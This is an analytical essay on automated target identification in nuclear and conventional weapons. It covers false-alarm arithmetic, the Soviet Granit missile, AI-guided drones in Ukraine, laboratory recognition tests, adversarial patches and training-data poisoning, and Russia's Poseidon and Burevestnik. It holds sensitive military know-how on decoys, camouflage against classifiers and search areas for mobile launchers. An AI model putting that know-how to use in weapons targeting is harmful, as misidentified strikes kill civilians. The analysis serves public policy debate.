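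For the same reason, disarming a warhead silently would not be enough. Frankel argued that the threatened country would have to see proof that the weapon was gone, or it might retaliate anyway. Likewise, an uncrewed bomber that disarmed its warhead but kept approaching would still look like an attack, while a turn for home would at least be visible.

The idea has come back several times. In 2001, former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices for American and Russian missiles, according to Cole (2001) in *Strategic Weapons*. Allen and Levin want an abort link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, because encryption and protection against tampering have improved so much. The case is stronger for cruise missiles, which fly for hours and can steer. Frankel suggested that a recalled cruise missile could turn towards empty ocean and climb to where radar would detect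 it. There is also time to recall an underwater weapon, but it is hard to reach by radio, which is a problem for proposals to require recall by law.

### Risk that adds up

Unlike a missile in a silo, which flies at most once, a loitering weapon flies on every patrol, and each flight is another chance for something to go wrong. If the chance of a serious fault on one patrol is *p*, and faults are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* patrols is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 patrols a year for 20 years, *n* is 600. If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one serious fault over that period is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent.

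The fault rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At one in 10,000, the chance over 20 years falls to about 6 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, the fault rate would have to be about one in 60,000.

The airborne alert offers a very rough comparison. Twelve bombers in the air at all times, on flights of about 24 hours, would make some 30,000 flights in seven years. Two accidents, at Palomares and Thule, scattered plutonium, which is about one per 15,000 flights. At that rate, 600 one-day patrols would have a 4 per cent chance of at least one such accident, and 600 three-day patrols about 11 per cent. But a "serious fault" on an uncrewed bomber is a broader category, because it would also include losing control of the aircraft, and the B-52s had crews who could deal with many problems before they became accidents.

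Faults may not be independent either, since identical aircraft run identical software. Horowitz and colleagues describe how eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation, parts of their fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. The pilots got home by following their tanker aircraft. Uncrewed bombers with a similar bug could all lose their navigation on the same day, with no pilots on board to steer by sight.

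## How a weapon identifies a target by itself

A weapon needs only good navigation to reach a fixed target, but a moving target is harder. An aircraft carrier can travel more than 50 km from its last known position in an hour, so a weapon sent to destroy it has to find it again with its own sensors. This requires automated target identification, which is software that decides from sensor data whether an object is a target. Engineers usually call it automatic target recognition.

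### From detection to homing

A weapon finds and attacks a target by itself in five stages. Suppose a weapon with a radar is searching a stretch of sea for an enemy aircraft carrier. Detection establishes that something is there, because an echo stands out from the reflections of the waves. Classification sorts the object into a broad type, such as a large ship rather than an island or a fishing boat. Identification establishes that the ship is an enemy aircraft carrier, rather than an oil tanker of similar length or a neutral country's carrier. Selection is the choice to attack this ship rather than another carrier 20 km away. Homing is steering towards the chosen ship as it moves, until the weapon hits it or explodes nearby.

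Engineers draw the line between classification and identification in different places, and many weapons perform only some of the stages. Homing is usually the easiest stage to automate, since the software only has to follow the same object from one moment to the next. The guidance kits on many Ukrainian drones do roughly this. Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* describes how an operator flies the drone close to the enemy and draws a box around a target on the screen, and the software then steers the drone into it. The operator has identified and selected the target before the software takes over.

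Advertising can make the difference hard to see. The maker of the Russian KUB loitering munition says the weapon recognises and classifies targets in real time, but Wilson and Donnelly think the technical documentation describes something closer to an ordinary GPS-guided weapon that locks on to contrast in an image.

### From sensor to decision

A weapon that identifies its own targets first records the scene with a sensor such as a radar, a sonar or an infrared camera. Software then picks out objects that stand out from the background as possible targets and discards most of the data. If it misses a carrier at this step, no later step can find it.

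Next, a classifier examines each candidate. The classifier is usually a machine-learning program trained on examples that include military targets, civilian objects and natural features. It gives the candidate a confidence score, say 0.92 for "aircraft carrier". Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold that people set in advance. In the drones that Wilson and Donnelly describe, the system locks on if the score is above the threshold, and can then guide a weapon to the target without any human check.

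An object that scores 0.92 as a carrier may be less than 92 per cent likely to be one, because carriers are a tiny share of the ships at sea but may have made up half the training pictures. Many classifiers also divide their score among the categories they were built with, so a type of ship missing from the list still gets one of the available labels, sometimes with a high score.

Some weapons identify targets without a trained classifier. The Harpy, for example, works from a list of radar frequencies. In their catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, Bode and Watts found references to AI technologies for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. A fixed list of frequencies is much easier to check than a trained classifier, but it can't identify a target that isn't transmitting, such as a missile launcher parked under trees.

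### Missed targets and false alarms

Software of this kind can miss a real target, or it can raise a false alarm by labelling something else as one. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the software labels as targets. In a made-up test with 100 carriers and 1,000 other ships, software with a threshold of 0.5 might find 98 carriers and wrongly flag 60 other ships, a false alarm rate of 6 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9, it might wrongly flag only five ships but find only 85 carriers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better sensors or a better classifier can reduce both.

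The right threshold for a strike depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the real probability that an object is a target, *F* the harm from striking the wrong object, and *M* the harm from letting a real target go. Striking makes sense only if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should strike only when the probability that the object is a target is above 99 per cent.

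For a nuclear weapon even that looks low, since a wrong strike could destroy a town or bring a neutral country into the war. But *M* may be very large too. A government already fighting a nuclear war might reason that every launcher it misses will destroy one of its cities, and accept a much lower threshold. Setting the threshold is therefore a political judgement that weighs the harm from a wrong strike against the harm from a missed launcher, and someone has to make it before launch, for circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

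### Five launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Even when software has low error rates, most of its alarms can be false if real targets are rare. Suppose a weapon searches a region with 10,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which five are mobile missile launchers. It detects 95 per cent of launchers and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. On average it will find 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 launchers. It will also flag 0.01 × 9,995, or about 100, of the other objects. Only about 4.5 per cent of its roughly 105 alarms will be correct.

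For 99 per cent of alarms to be right, there can be only one false alarm for every 99 correct ones. With 4.75 correct alarms, that allows 4.75 ÷ 99 = 0.048 false alarms among 9,995 objects, a false alarm rate of about one in 200,000. The table compares lowering the false alarm rate with other ways of improving the result.

| Change from the first case | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
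|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| False alarm rate of 1 in 200,000 | 4.75 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |
| Three independent sensors must agree | 4.3 | 0.01 | 99.8% |
| People narrow the search to 100 objects, including all five launchers | 4.75 | 0.95 | 83% |

A false-alarm rate of one in 200,000 would be hard to prove as well as to reach. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* independent cases produces no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To reach that confidence, the developers would have to test the software on about 600,000 different non-targets, under realistic conditions, without a single false alarm.

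Modern drones already merge images, heat, sound and radar, according to Wilson and Donnelly. Combining sensors could be a much easier solution, but the figures in the table apply only if the sensors make unrelated mistakes. A lorry with the size, shape and hot engine of a launcher could fool a camera, a heat sensor and a radar at once, so the third sensor would add almost nothing.

Narrowing the search helps because it makes targets less rare, and this favours weapons aimed at ships. If a carrier is one of 40 large ships in an area and the error rates are the same as before, about 71 per cent of alarms will be right. If the carrier has left, every alarm is false, and the chance of at least one among 40 other ships is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. A weapon that keeps looking until it finds something, like the imagined carrier-hunting vehicle, could be most dangerous when no carrier is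 in the area.

### Where the software goes wrong

These calculations all treat the error rates as fixed, but they would change in a war. A classifier's measured error rate applies to conditions like those of the test. The same classifier may identify launchers well in open country in summer and badly under snow, behind smoke or beside burning vehicles. Wilson and Donnelly give the example of software that must distinguish a tank hidden among trees and bushes from a farm tractor parked in almost the same spot.

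Real nuclear data is scarcer for some tasks than for others. For early warning, sensors have recorded many ballistic missile launches, though Hruby and Miller note that developers may have to simulate data for newer or less tested missiles. Mobile launchers are probably harder, because their owners hide them and nobody has ever seen them dispersed in a nuclear war. Simulated pictures of them would contain the developers' guesses about camouflage and behaviour. If the developers tested the software on pictures from the same simulation, it could score very well even if those guesses were wrong.

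The opponent will also try to deceive the sensors. *Kamikazes* (Tokarev, 2014), a study of Soviet plans to attack American aircraft carriers, reports at least two cases in which the US Navy put a large oiler or supply ship in the carrier's place at the centre of a formation, while the carrier sailed alone elsewhere. The substitute ship had an enhanced radar signature that made it look as big as a carrier on Soviet bombers' screens, and it transmitted a carrier's navigation signal.

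The Soviet solution was to send two reconnaissance aircraft in below 200 metres to find the carrier by eye and radio its position to the bombers. Nobody expected the crews to come back. The decoy had fooled human radar operators, so people make this kind of error too. But the Soviet commanders knew they might be looking at a decoy and had another way to check, which an uncrewed weapon on its own may lack.

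Other tricks work only on software. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern or texture designed to confuse a classifier. Placed on or near a tank, it can make the software miss the tank or label it a rock or a civilian vehicle. An opponent with access to the training data can also "poison" it with examples that teach the software to make a mistake. Hruby and Miller say this poisoning is often hard to detect until the mistake happens. They wanted developers to test for both kinds of attack before putting AI in a nuclear weapon system, and to keep checking afterwards, but in 2021 they thought the methods for such testing were at a very early stage.

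Hiding a target makes the attacker's strike fail. Making a harmless object look like a target is worse, because it can cause a nuclear strike on people who have no part in the war. If many weapons run the same software, a trick that works on one could work on all of them.

### Cold War weapons with their own seekers

Some nuclear weapons could already find their own way to a moving target in the 1960s. The American Bomarc was an air-defence missile for destroying Soviet bombers, and most of those built carried a nuclear warhead. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing CIM-10 Bomarc*, it was in service from 1960 to 1972, and controllers on the ground guided it to the vicinity of its target, where its own seeker took over. DVIDS's *Tinker celebrates 75 Years*, an American military account, says the missile's radar took over at 10 miles (16 km). It also counts an explosion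 within a few miles of the bomber as a success. That distance seems large for a warhead of about 10 kilotons, though a near miss was certainly enough.

During development, the seeker either failed to lock on or armed and detonated the warhead too early, according to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *Bomarc A*. In wartime, such a fault could have caused a nuclear explosion in the wrong place, perhaps over the United States or Canada. But it would have been a failure of homing or fusing rather than identification, because people and computers on the ground had already identified the bomber and assigned the missile to it. None of these accounts mentions the Bomarc comparing several aircraft and choosing one.

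The Soviet Kh-22, an anti-ship missile for bombers, did even less on its own. Tokarev writes that the first and most numerous model had to pick up the target with its own radar while still hanging under the aircraft. The crew selected the ship and the missile followed it, but the bomber had to stay within reach of American fighters until launch. The missile could carry a nuclear warhead of 20 to 200 kilotons. Soviet planners wanted three to five aircraft in each regiment's strike to carry nuclear missiles, because they calculated that sinking a carrier could take twelve conventional hits but only one nuclear hit.

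The P-700 Granit, which entered Soviet service in 1983, came much closer to choosing its own target. Submarines and large surface ships fired it at carrier groups up to about 600 km away. FAS's *P-700 3M-45 Granat SS-N-19 SHIPWRECK* lists a conventional warhead with 750 kg of explosive and a 500-kiloton nuclear warhead. The Russian specialist blog MilitaryRussia.Ru (2017) reports that the designers intended the missile to choose the main target in a formation without contact with the ship that fired it.

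According to the blog, the crew entered a target type before launch. Once the missile's radar found the formation, the software could pick out the largest ship by comparing each ship's size and distance from the point where planners expected the target to be. Missiles fired together exchanged data and divided the targets among themselves. Each then switched off its radar, dropped to low altitude, flew to where its ship should be, and switched the radar on again for the final approach.

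Missilery.info's *Anti-ship cruise missile P-700 Granite (3M-45)* goes further. It says the onboard computer stored data on modern classes of ships and on typical formations, so it could tell a carrier group from a convoy or a landing force. It also says that one missile flew high to find targets for the rest, and another took its place if defenders shot it down. These claims should be treated with caution, because the article also calls the missile almost impossible to shoot down and dates the decree adopting Granit to five months before the tests ended. MilitaryRussia.Ru mentions the stored ship images only as hearsay. The simpler rule about size and position is more believable, and 1970s computers could have applied it.

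A weapon following that rule could have mistaken the American decoy for its target. The decoy was an oiler with an enhanced radar signature, sailing at the centre of the formation, so it would probably have been both the largest echo and the closest to the expected point.

People also did most of the searching. Tokarev considers finding and tracking the carriers the main problem in the whole Soviet plan. The most reliable solution was a ship that followed the carrier within sight and reported its position, often in Morse code. Two hours before firing, the submarines had to come up to periscope depth and raise their antennas to receive this information. At top speed, Granit flies 600 km in about a quarter of an hour, during which a carrier moves about 14 km. The missile therefore had to choose among a few ships in a small area where people had just seen the enemy.

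Granit is at least a partial counterexample to Hruby and Miller's view that no nuclear weapon system in 2021 could identify a target automatically. Russia still had the missile in service then, and its software apparently chose which ship to attack. It is unclear whether the nuclear version used the same logic. MilitaryRussia.Ru mentions nuclear warheads only for attacks on submarines, but Tokarev writes that almost all Soviet anti-carrier submarines carried nuclear-armed anti-carrier missiles and torpedoes on routine patrols. With a 500-kiloton warhead, the choice of ship would have mattered less, because the explosion could destroy or cripple several ships close together.

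Whether Granit had a preset target is debatable. People chose the carrier group but not the individual ship, so the answer depends on which counts as the target. The same question affects what "specific target" means in law. On either reading, the claim that no machine has ever chosen the target of a nuclear-capable weapon is too strong. But Granit's choice was narrow, and people had supplied the target's location and type minutes earlier. The carrier-hunting vehicle would be new because it would search a whole sea for days, long after any human sighting had gone out of date.

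## How well automated target identification works

Nobody appears to have published a false alarm rate for target identification software in combat. The evidence comes from reports on the war in Ukraine, which mostly record hits, and from laboratory tests, which measure errors but usually under easier conditions than combat.

### Ukrainian drones

Russia and Ukraine have increasingly focused on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In March 2025 CSIS reported that the range at which Ukrainian software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A longer range helps against jamming. Portable Russian jammers protect a valuable object within roughly 200–300 metres, so a drone that locks on from 1 km away no longer needs its radio link by the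 time the jammer can affect it. These figures don't measure accuracy, since software could recognise targets at 2 km and still mistake lorries for tanks.

The rise in strike success from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent with autonomous navigation is even weaker evidence of how well machines identify targets, because the last stage of that navigation starts only after the operator has confirmed the target. Much of the gain comes from replacing piloting skill. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that without the software even highly skilled pilots usually succeed only 30–50 per cent of the time. The success rate also doesn't show how often drones hit the wrong object, the error that matters most for a nuclear weapon, and a hit on an inflatable tank might well count as a success.

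Some Ukrainian products detect targets by themselves. ZIR System makes a module about the size of a bar of soap whose software has categories for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. CSIS reports that the module locks on from 1 km away, hits within about 90 cm and can follow a vehicle moving at 64 km/h. These figures don't measure how often the software mistakes a minivan for an armoured vehicle.

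CSIS reports that AI software detects decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also that inflatable tanks, false artillery positions, fog, snow and dense cities confuse both algorithms and operators. Both findings are probably true at different times, because each side keeps changing its decoys and engineers keep retraining the software on new battlefield images.

Use of the technology has grown greatly since then. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. In September 2026 a defence source told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of over 200 km. The newsletter Trench Art describes AI guidance spreading to short-range drones in 2025 and to medium-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026.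 Armed forces would be unlikely to buy so many if the software were useless, but a weapon can be worth buying even if it hits the wrong target fairly often.

### Drones that choose their own targets

Many Russian drones with AI do less than their reputation suggests. Bondar (2026) examined several of them for CSIS in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The Molniya is a cheap foam-and-plywood drone, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. Its software, like that of many Ukrainian guidance kits, only follows a target that an operator has already locked on to, and does not classify the target. Russian reports credit the more expensive Lancet with AI that can strike fast-moving boats, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

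The V2U is a stronger candidate for full autonomy. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no communications equipment. They carried a small Nvidia computer that reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available image-recognition program. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. That incident is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems, because drones intercepted a month later still had modems, and an operator could perhaps have redirected the group.

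The evidence from a later attack is better. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on a strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators found that the drone had a camera and an Nvidia computer but no antenna, and that it had flown in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The computer was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the types of target the software had learned to recognise. They believe an operator sets a place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks its own aim point there, such as a propane tank. Granit did something similar with a group of ships.

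The investigators belong to one side in the war, though the reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. If the investigators' account is right, people sent the drone to a petrol station and it hit one, so the software may not have misidentified anything. The drones were Molniyas, a model that Bondar had described months earlier as unable to classify targets, so the software had apparently changed quickly.

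Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian test drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight around mid-2024. An error rate can't be calculated from any of these cases without knowing how many people, cars and buildings the drones flew past without attacking.

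### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Laboratory tests can supply those missing numbers because researchers know what is in every picture. The most relevant sensor for a weapon that searches for vehicles over a large area is probably synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud.

Researchers have tested target recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images for more than 25 years with MSTAR, a public collection that shows ten types of military vehicle. Modern software identifies the vehicle correctly about 99 per cent of the time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the vehicle in every picture, left only a narrow frame of ground around the edge, and trained the software on what remained. The software was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.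 The training and test pictures showed much the same ground, so the software could score well by recognising the ground rather than the vehicle.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. When Shaya trained software on two simple settings and tested it on three cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 97 to 23 per cent. Hiding the background raised it to 31 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A model first trained on about 180,000 other radar images did no better.

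In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in infrared images, which record heat. Their software only had to find vehicles in drone images, not identify their type. They used a standard score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the vehicles, avoiding false detections and outlining each vehicle precisely.

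| Task | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the vehicle in a radar image (Shaya) | Per cent correct | 96.8 | 22.8 in new settings |
| Name the vehicle when the radar looks down at a new angle (Shaya) | Per cent correct | 83–89 | 57 at 15° from the nearest training angle, 26 at 45° |
| Find vehicles in infrared images from drones (Eker and colleagues) | Detection score | 63.3 | 50.8 from a similar viewpoint, 25.6 from much lower down |

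Shaya's figures probably overstate how hard it would be to identify a missile launcher. Telling 40 cars, vans and trucks apart is harder than telling a large launcher from a car, and a military programme could collect far more training images. In other respects the test was too easy, because every picture contained exactly one vehicle, which somebody had already located, and the right answer was always among the options. A weapon searching a forest would also have to reject barns, boulders and timber lorries.

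Training software on images of some vehicles can make it worse at recognising others. In one of Shaya's experiments, the software had training images of most vehicles from the new angle but none of a few others. At a 45° difference, it recognised those few only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it had no images of any vehicle from that angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. A new type of launcher, or a civilian lorry that the developers never photographed from the right angle, would present the same problem.

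Training data from the new settings helps a great deal. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from those settings, the two low scores in the table rose to 67.5 and 52.3. For situations where such images don't exist, they tried using generative AI to turn ordinary colour photographs into artificial infrared ones. The best versions gave a little over half the improvement that real images did. But one method sometimes shifted the vehicles within the picture, and training on its output made detection worse than adding no images at all.

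A nuclear state could use the same technique to prepare for an opponent's forests and roads, since satellites can photograph them. Launchers are harder to prepare for because their heat depends on things like how recently the engine has run, which a colour photograph does not show.

### Camouflage and deliberate deception

These tests involved no opponent. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that special coatings and heat management can weaken infrared detection by reducing a vehicle's contrast with its surroundings or breaking up its heat pattern. A defender doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's software to use this kind of camouflage.

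Adversarial patterns, which target the software, also work in infrared. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers wore specially designed clothing in front of a thermal camera. The attack worked about equally well in different weather, succeeding in 78 per cent of images in sunshine, 76 per cent under cloud and 75 per cent in fog. Each figure is based on 1,200 images.

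An opponent usually won't have a copy of the weapon's software or training data, so it matters whether a pattern works on systems and images it was not designed for. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes patterns designed on one collection of infrared images and applied unchanged to four others. The attack worked 96 per cent of the time against one detector on one of the new collections, but only 18 per cent of the time against another detector on a collection with more varied weather. Neither an opponent nor the weapon's owner could be sure whether such a pattern would work.

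Both studies hid people from detection software and did not test vehicles, so they are not direct evidence that a pattern could make a farm lorry look like a missile launcher. Defences are also improving. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to software that fits its training images only superficially, and reports better resistance after adding physical knowledge about how objects give off heat.

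### Fixed targets

How well a machine identifies targets matters little for a nuclear weapon aimed at a city, a silo or an air base, because the weapon only has to navigate there. Ukraine's long-range drones are the closest conventional parallel. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that each mission comes with a plan of 15 to 20 pages, including satellite images and information on air defences. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but an operator mainly controls the final approach, because the drone has to get past pipes and other structures to hit a particular spot, which a nuclear warhead would not need to do.

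The blogger pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. The launchers are fixed targets while they are there. Identification becomes necessary once a crisis has begun and the launchers have driven out.

### Finding mobile launchers

Estimates of how many dispersed launchers an attacker could find differ widely. At the high end, pimpale argues that in the mid-2030s large networks of satellites, with AI to analyse the images, could locate most of them. The argument is qualitative because much of the information needed for a proper calculation is secret. pimpale also assumes that AI will make satellites far cheaper, and concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

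Evidence from the 1991 Gulf War supports the sceptics. American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Sensors and software are much better now, but Russian launchers can hide in forests, while Iraq is mostly open desert.

Automated searches for related targets have produced some encouraging results. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) describes an earlier search of satellite images by Marcum and colleagues. Their software cut the area that people had to examine by a factor of 660, to about 135 km², which implies an original area of roughly 90,000 km². People then checked about 2,100 candidate sites in an average of 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching by eye alone.

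Unlike air-defence sites, however, mobile launchers move. If a launcher can travel at 50 km/h in any direction, then *t* hours after the last sighting it could be anywhere in a circle of π × (50*t*)² km², which reaches 90,000 km² after about three hours and 20 minutes. Real launchers are mostly confined to roads, so the true area is smaller, perhaps much smaller. But in the 42 minutes it took to check the candidates, a launcher could have driven 35 km at that speed.

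The 2020 study's training data also differed from what a real search would encounter. Its detectors for missiles and launcher vehicles learned from about four negative examples for every positive one, but a real region could have thousands of ordinary lorries for each launcher.

A weapon that had to search such a region alone would need much better sensors than a Ukrainian drone. Suppose a cruise missile flies at 900 km/h and can recognise a vehicle up to 1 km away on either side. It would cover 1,800 km² an hour, so searching 90,000 km² would take 50 hours. Radar has a much longer range than a small camera, but it also has the problems with new backgrounds and viewing angles that Shaya measured.

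The task is much easier if satellites or aircraft find the launcher first. The launcher could move at most 25 km during a half-hour flight, which leaves a circle of about 2,000 km² to search. The missile above could cover that in little more than an hour even with its short-range sensor, and a longer-range radar would shorten this. People could also check the original sighting before launch. If autonomous identification ever works against launchers, it will probably work first in this kind of final search, after surveillance has narrowed the area.

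Ukraine has shown that such a division of labour can work. CSIS describes a 2024 demonstration in which a V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew 95 km into contested territory despite jamming and found a battery of Buk launchers, which fire air-defence missiles from vehicles. The drone sent back the coordinates, and Ukrainian rocket artillery struck the battery. We can't tell from one success how many other searches found nothing. Nuclear launchers can also hide deep inside their own country, whereas Buk launchers have to operate near the front.

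### Finding a carrier group

Aircraft carriers are easier to recognise than launchers because they are few, very large, and unable to hide under trees or in barns. But they have more space to move in, since they do not have to follow roads. An hour after the last sighting, a carrier sailing at 50 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 8,000 km², and after a day the circle would cover about 4.5 million km². In a busy strait, a weapon might have to reject dozens of tankers and container ships, while in the open ocean the nearest large ship may well be one of the carrier's escorts.

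Navies rarely publish tests of carrier recognition, so the best recent evidence concerns much smaller craft. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested ways to detect uncrewed attack boats disguised as harmless vessels to deceive shore cameras. The method checks whether a boat that looks harmless also moves like one. The tests used recorded approaches by harmless boats and simulated attack runs towards a protected site. The check forced attackers to choose between a greater risk of detection and tight limits on their speed and course. Trials at sea have yet to confirm this result.

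The same idea could help a weapon recognize decoys like the supply ships that stood in for American carriers in the Cold War. A substitute ship can copy a carrier's radar echo fairly cheaply, but it may struggle to match a carrier's speed, and it doesn't need to turn into the wind to launch aircraft. To detect these differences, a weapon has to track the ship for some time. An underwater vehicle or a loitering aircraft could do that, but a fast missile on its final approach could not.

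### The limits of conventional experience

People usually choose the area where Ukraine's drones operate, and many civilians have left the front line, so most vehicles there are likely to be military. Even mediocre software can get most of its alarms right under those conditions. That accuracy would not carry over to a search for a few launchers in a country whose roads are still full of civilian traffic.

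Mistakes also cost the attacker little, since the first Molniyas reportedly sold for about $300 each. CSIS found that autonomous navigation reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, which saves an army a lot of money even if some of those drones hit decoys. Commanders can reasonably judge the software by what it costs to destroy a tank, but a nuclear state would need to know how often it strikes the wrong target, which field reports mostly leave out.

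More use will not necessarily solve this. If 10,000 Hornet flights had produced no wrong strikes, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300 flights. That would be an excellent record for a conventional drone, but it would apply only to the targets, places and weather of those flights, and to the version of the software they used. Engineers keep changing the software, so old flights become less useful for estimating the current version's error rate.

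Conventional forces can tolerate some targeting failures and use them to improve their software. Russia's Kronshtadt Group, a drone maker, has developed a system called Mushtra-E that automatically retrains recognition software on images from the user's own drones. A nuclear weapon's software could learn from exercises and from conventional versions of the same weapon, but not from its own strikes. In Ukraine, both sides reveal their decoys by using them. A nuclear state can keep its best decoys in storage until a crisis, so an opponent's software might encounter them for the first time in a nuclear war.

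## The Russian and North Korean weapons closest to the definition

Granit flew for about a quarter of an hour and chose among a few ships at the end. Three newer weapons would travel for many hours or even days without a crew: Russia's underwater vehicle Poseidon and cruise missile Burevestnik, and North Korea's underwater vehicle Haeil. Such long journeys give their owners more reason to automate navigation, waiting and perhaps targeting. Both governments advertise the weapons' range but disclose almost nothing about their guidance, so the evidence on autonomy is mostly indirect.

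### Poseidon

Poseidon is essentially an enormous torpedo powered by a nuclear reactor. Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018 together with Burevestnik. He justified both as a response to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them (Liang and Karamitsu, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, 2025). *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon that would cross the Atlantic or Pacific and destroy coastal targets in the United States after the first exchange of a nuclear war.

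Nilsen gives Poseidon's length as 24 metres, its reported range as 10,000 km and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) cites an estimate by arms control experts that the warhead yields two megatons, but says there are almost no firm details of the weapon's performance.

Russia has tested the weapon in stages. In February 2019 the defence ministry released a video that supposedly showed an underwater trial. In January 2023 state media reported that the submarine Belgorod had ejected mock-ups, probably without any reactor running. On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that a Poseidon had for the first time both left a submarine and started its reactor. He said it had run for "a certain" time and gave no distance. TWZ dates this test to 28 October and found no independent verification, although six unidentified ships were off Novaya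 Zemlya that day, well away from civilian routes. Even if Putin's account is accurate, starting a reactor at sea is not evidence that the vehicle can navigate across an ocean.

The submarines are further along than the weapon. Belgorod, a converted missile submarine that can carry six Poseidons, entered service in 2022. Khabarovsk is the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon. It was due in service in 2020, but the shipyard launched it only on 1 November 2025, and Russian military blogs reported its first sea trial on 17 August 2026. Work on a sister ship, Orenburg, began in 2025. Russia is also building a facility for Poseidon in the Pacific, where Khabarovsk will be based.

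Russian experts told the newspaper Izvestia that they expect the navy to receive Khabarovsk within a year or two and the first Poseidons to begin combat duty before 2030. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) relayed their remarks in *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026). One of them, Dmitry Boltenkov, said that Poseidon can stay motionless in the ocean until it receives a signal to start its mission, and that it can also strike groups of ships. If Boltenkov is right on both points, the weapon is much closer to full autonomy than its coastal mission suggests.

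### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says has practically unlimited range. Its reactor would let it take long detours and approach from a direction with few defences. People close to the Russian military have called it a "revenge" weapon, which suggests it is meant for a second strike. But Hecla and Kemp (2026) point out in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* that a missile able to wait and then arrive at a set time could also be used in a first strike.

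Hecla and Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that the missile is 9.5 metres long, based on comparing it in official videos with objects of known size, such as a work bench and a fire extinguisher. They also estimate that it flies below the speed of sound. The engine is most likely a turbojet in which air passes straight through the hot reactor core and out of the back.

Russia made more than a dozen failed launches of the Burevestnik before 2020, although US intelligence counted at least two as partial successes. In October 2023 Putin claimed a successful test, and C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that many Western experts had been sceptical about the missile. The evidence for the flight of 21 October 2025 is better. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, reported that the missile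 had covered 14,000 km in about 15 hours. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* says Norway confirmed the launch from Novaya Zemlya, and Hecla and Kemp cite Norwegian officials who said the missile flew "significantly longer than before" but gave no distance.

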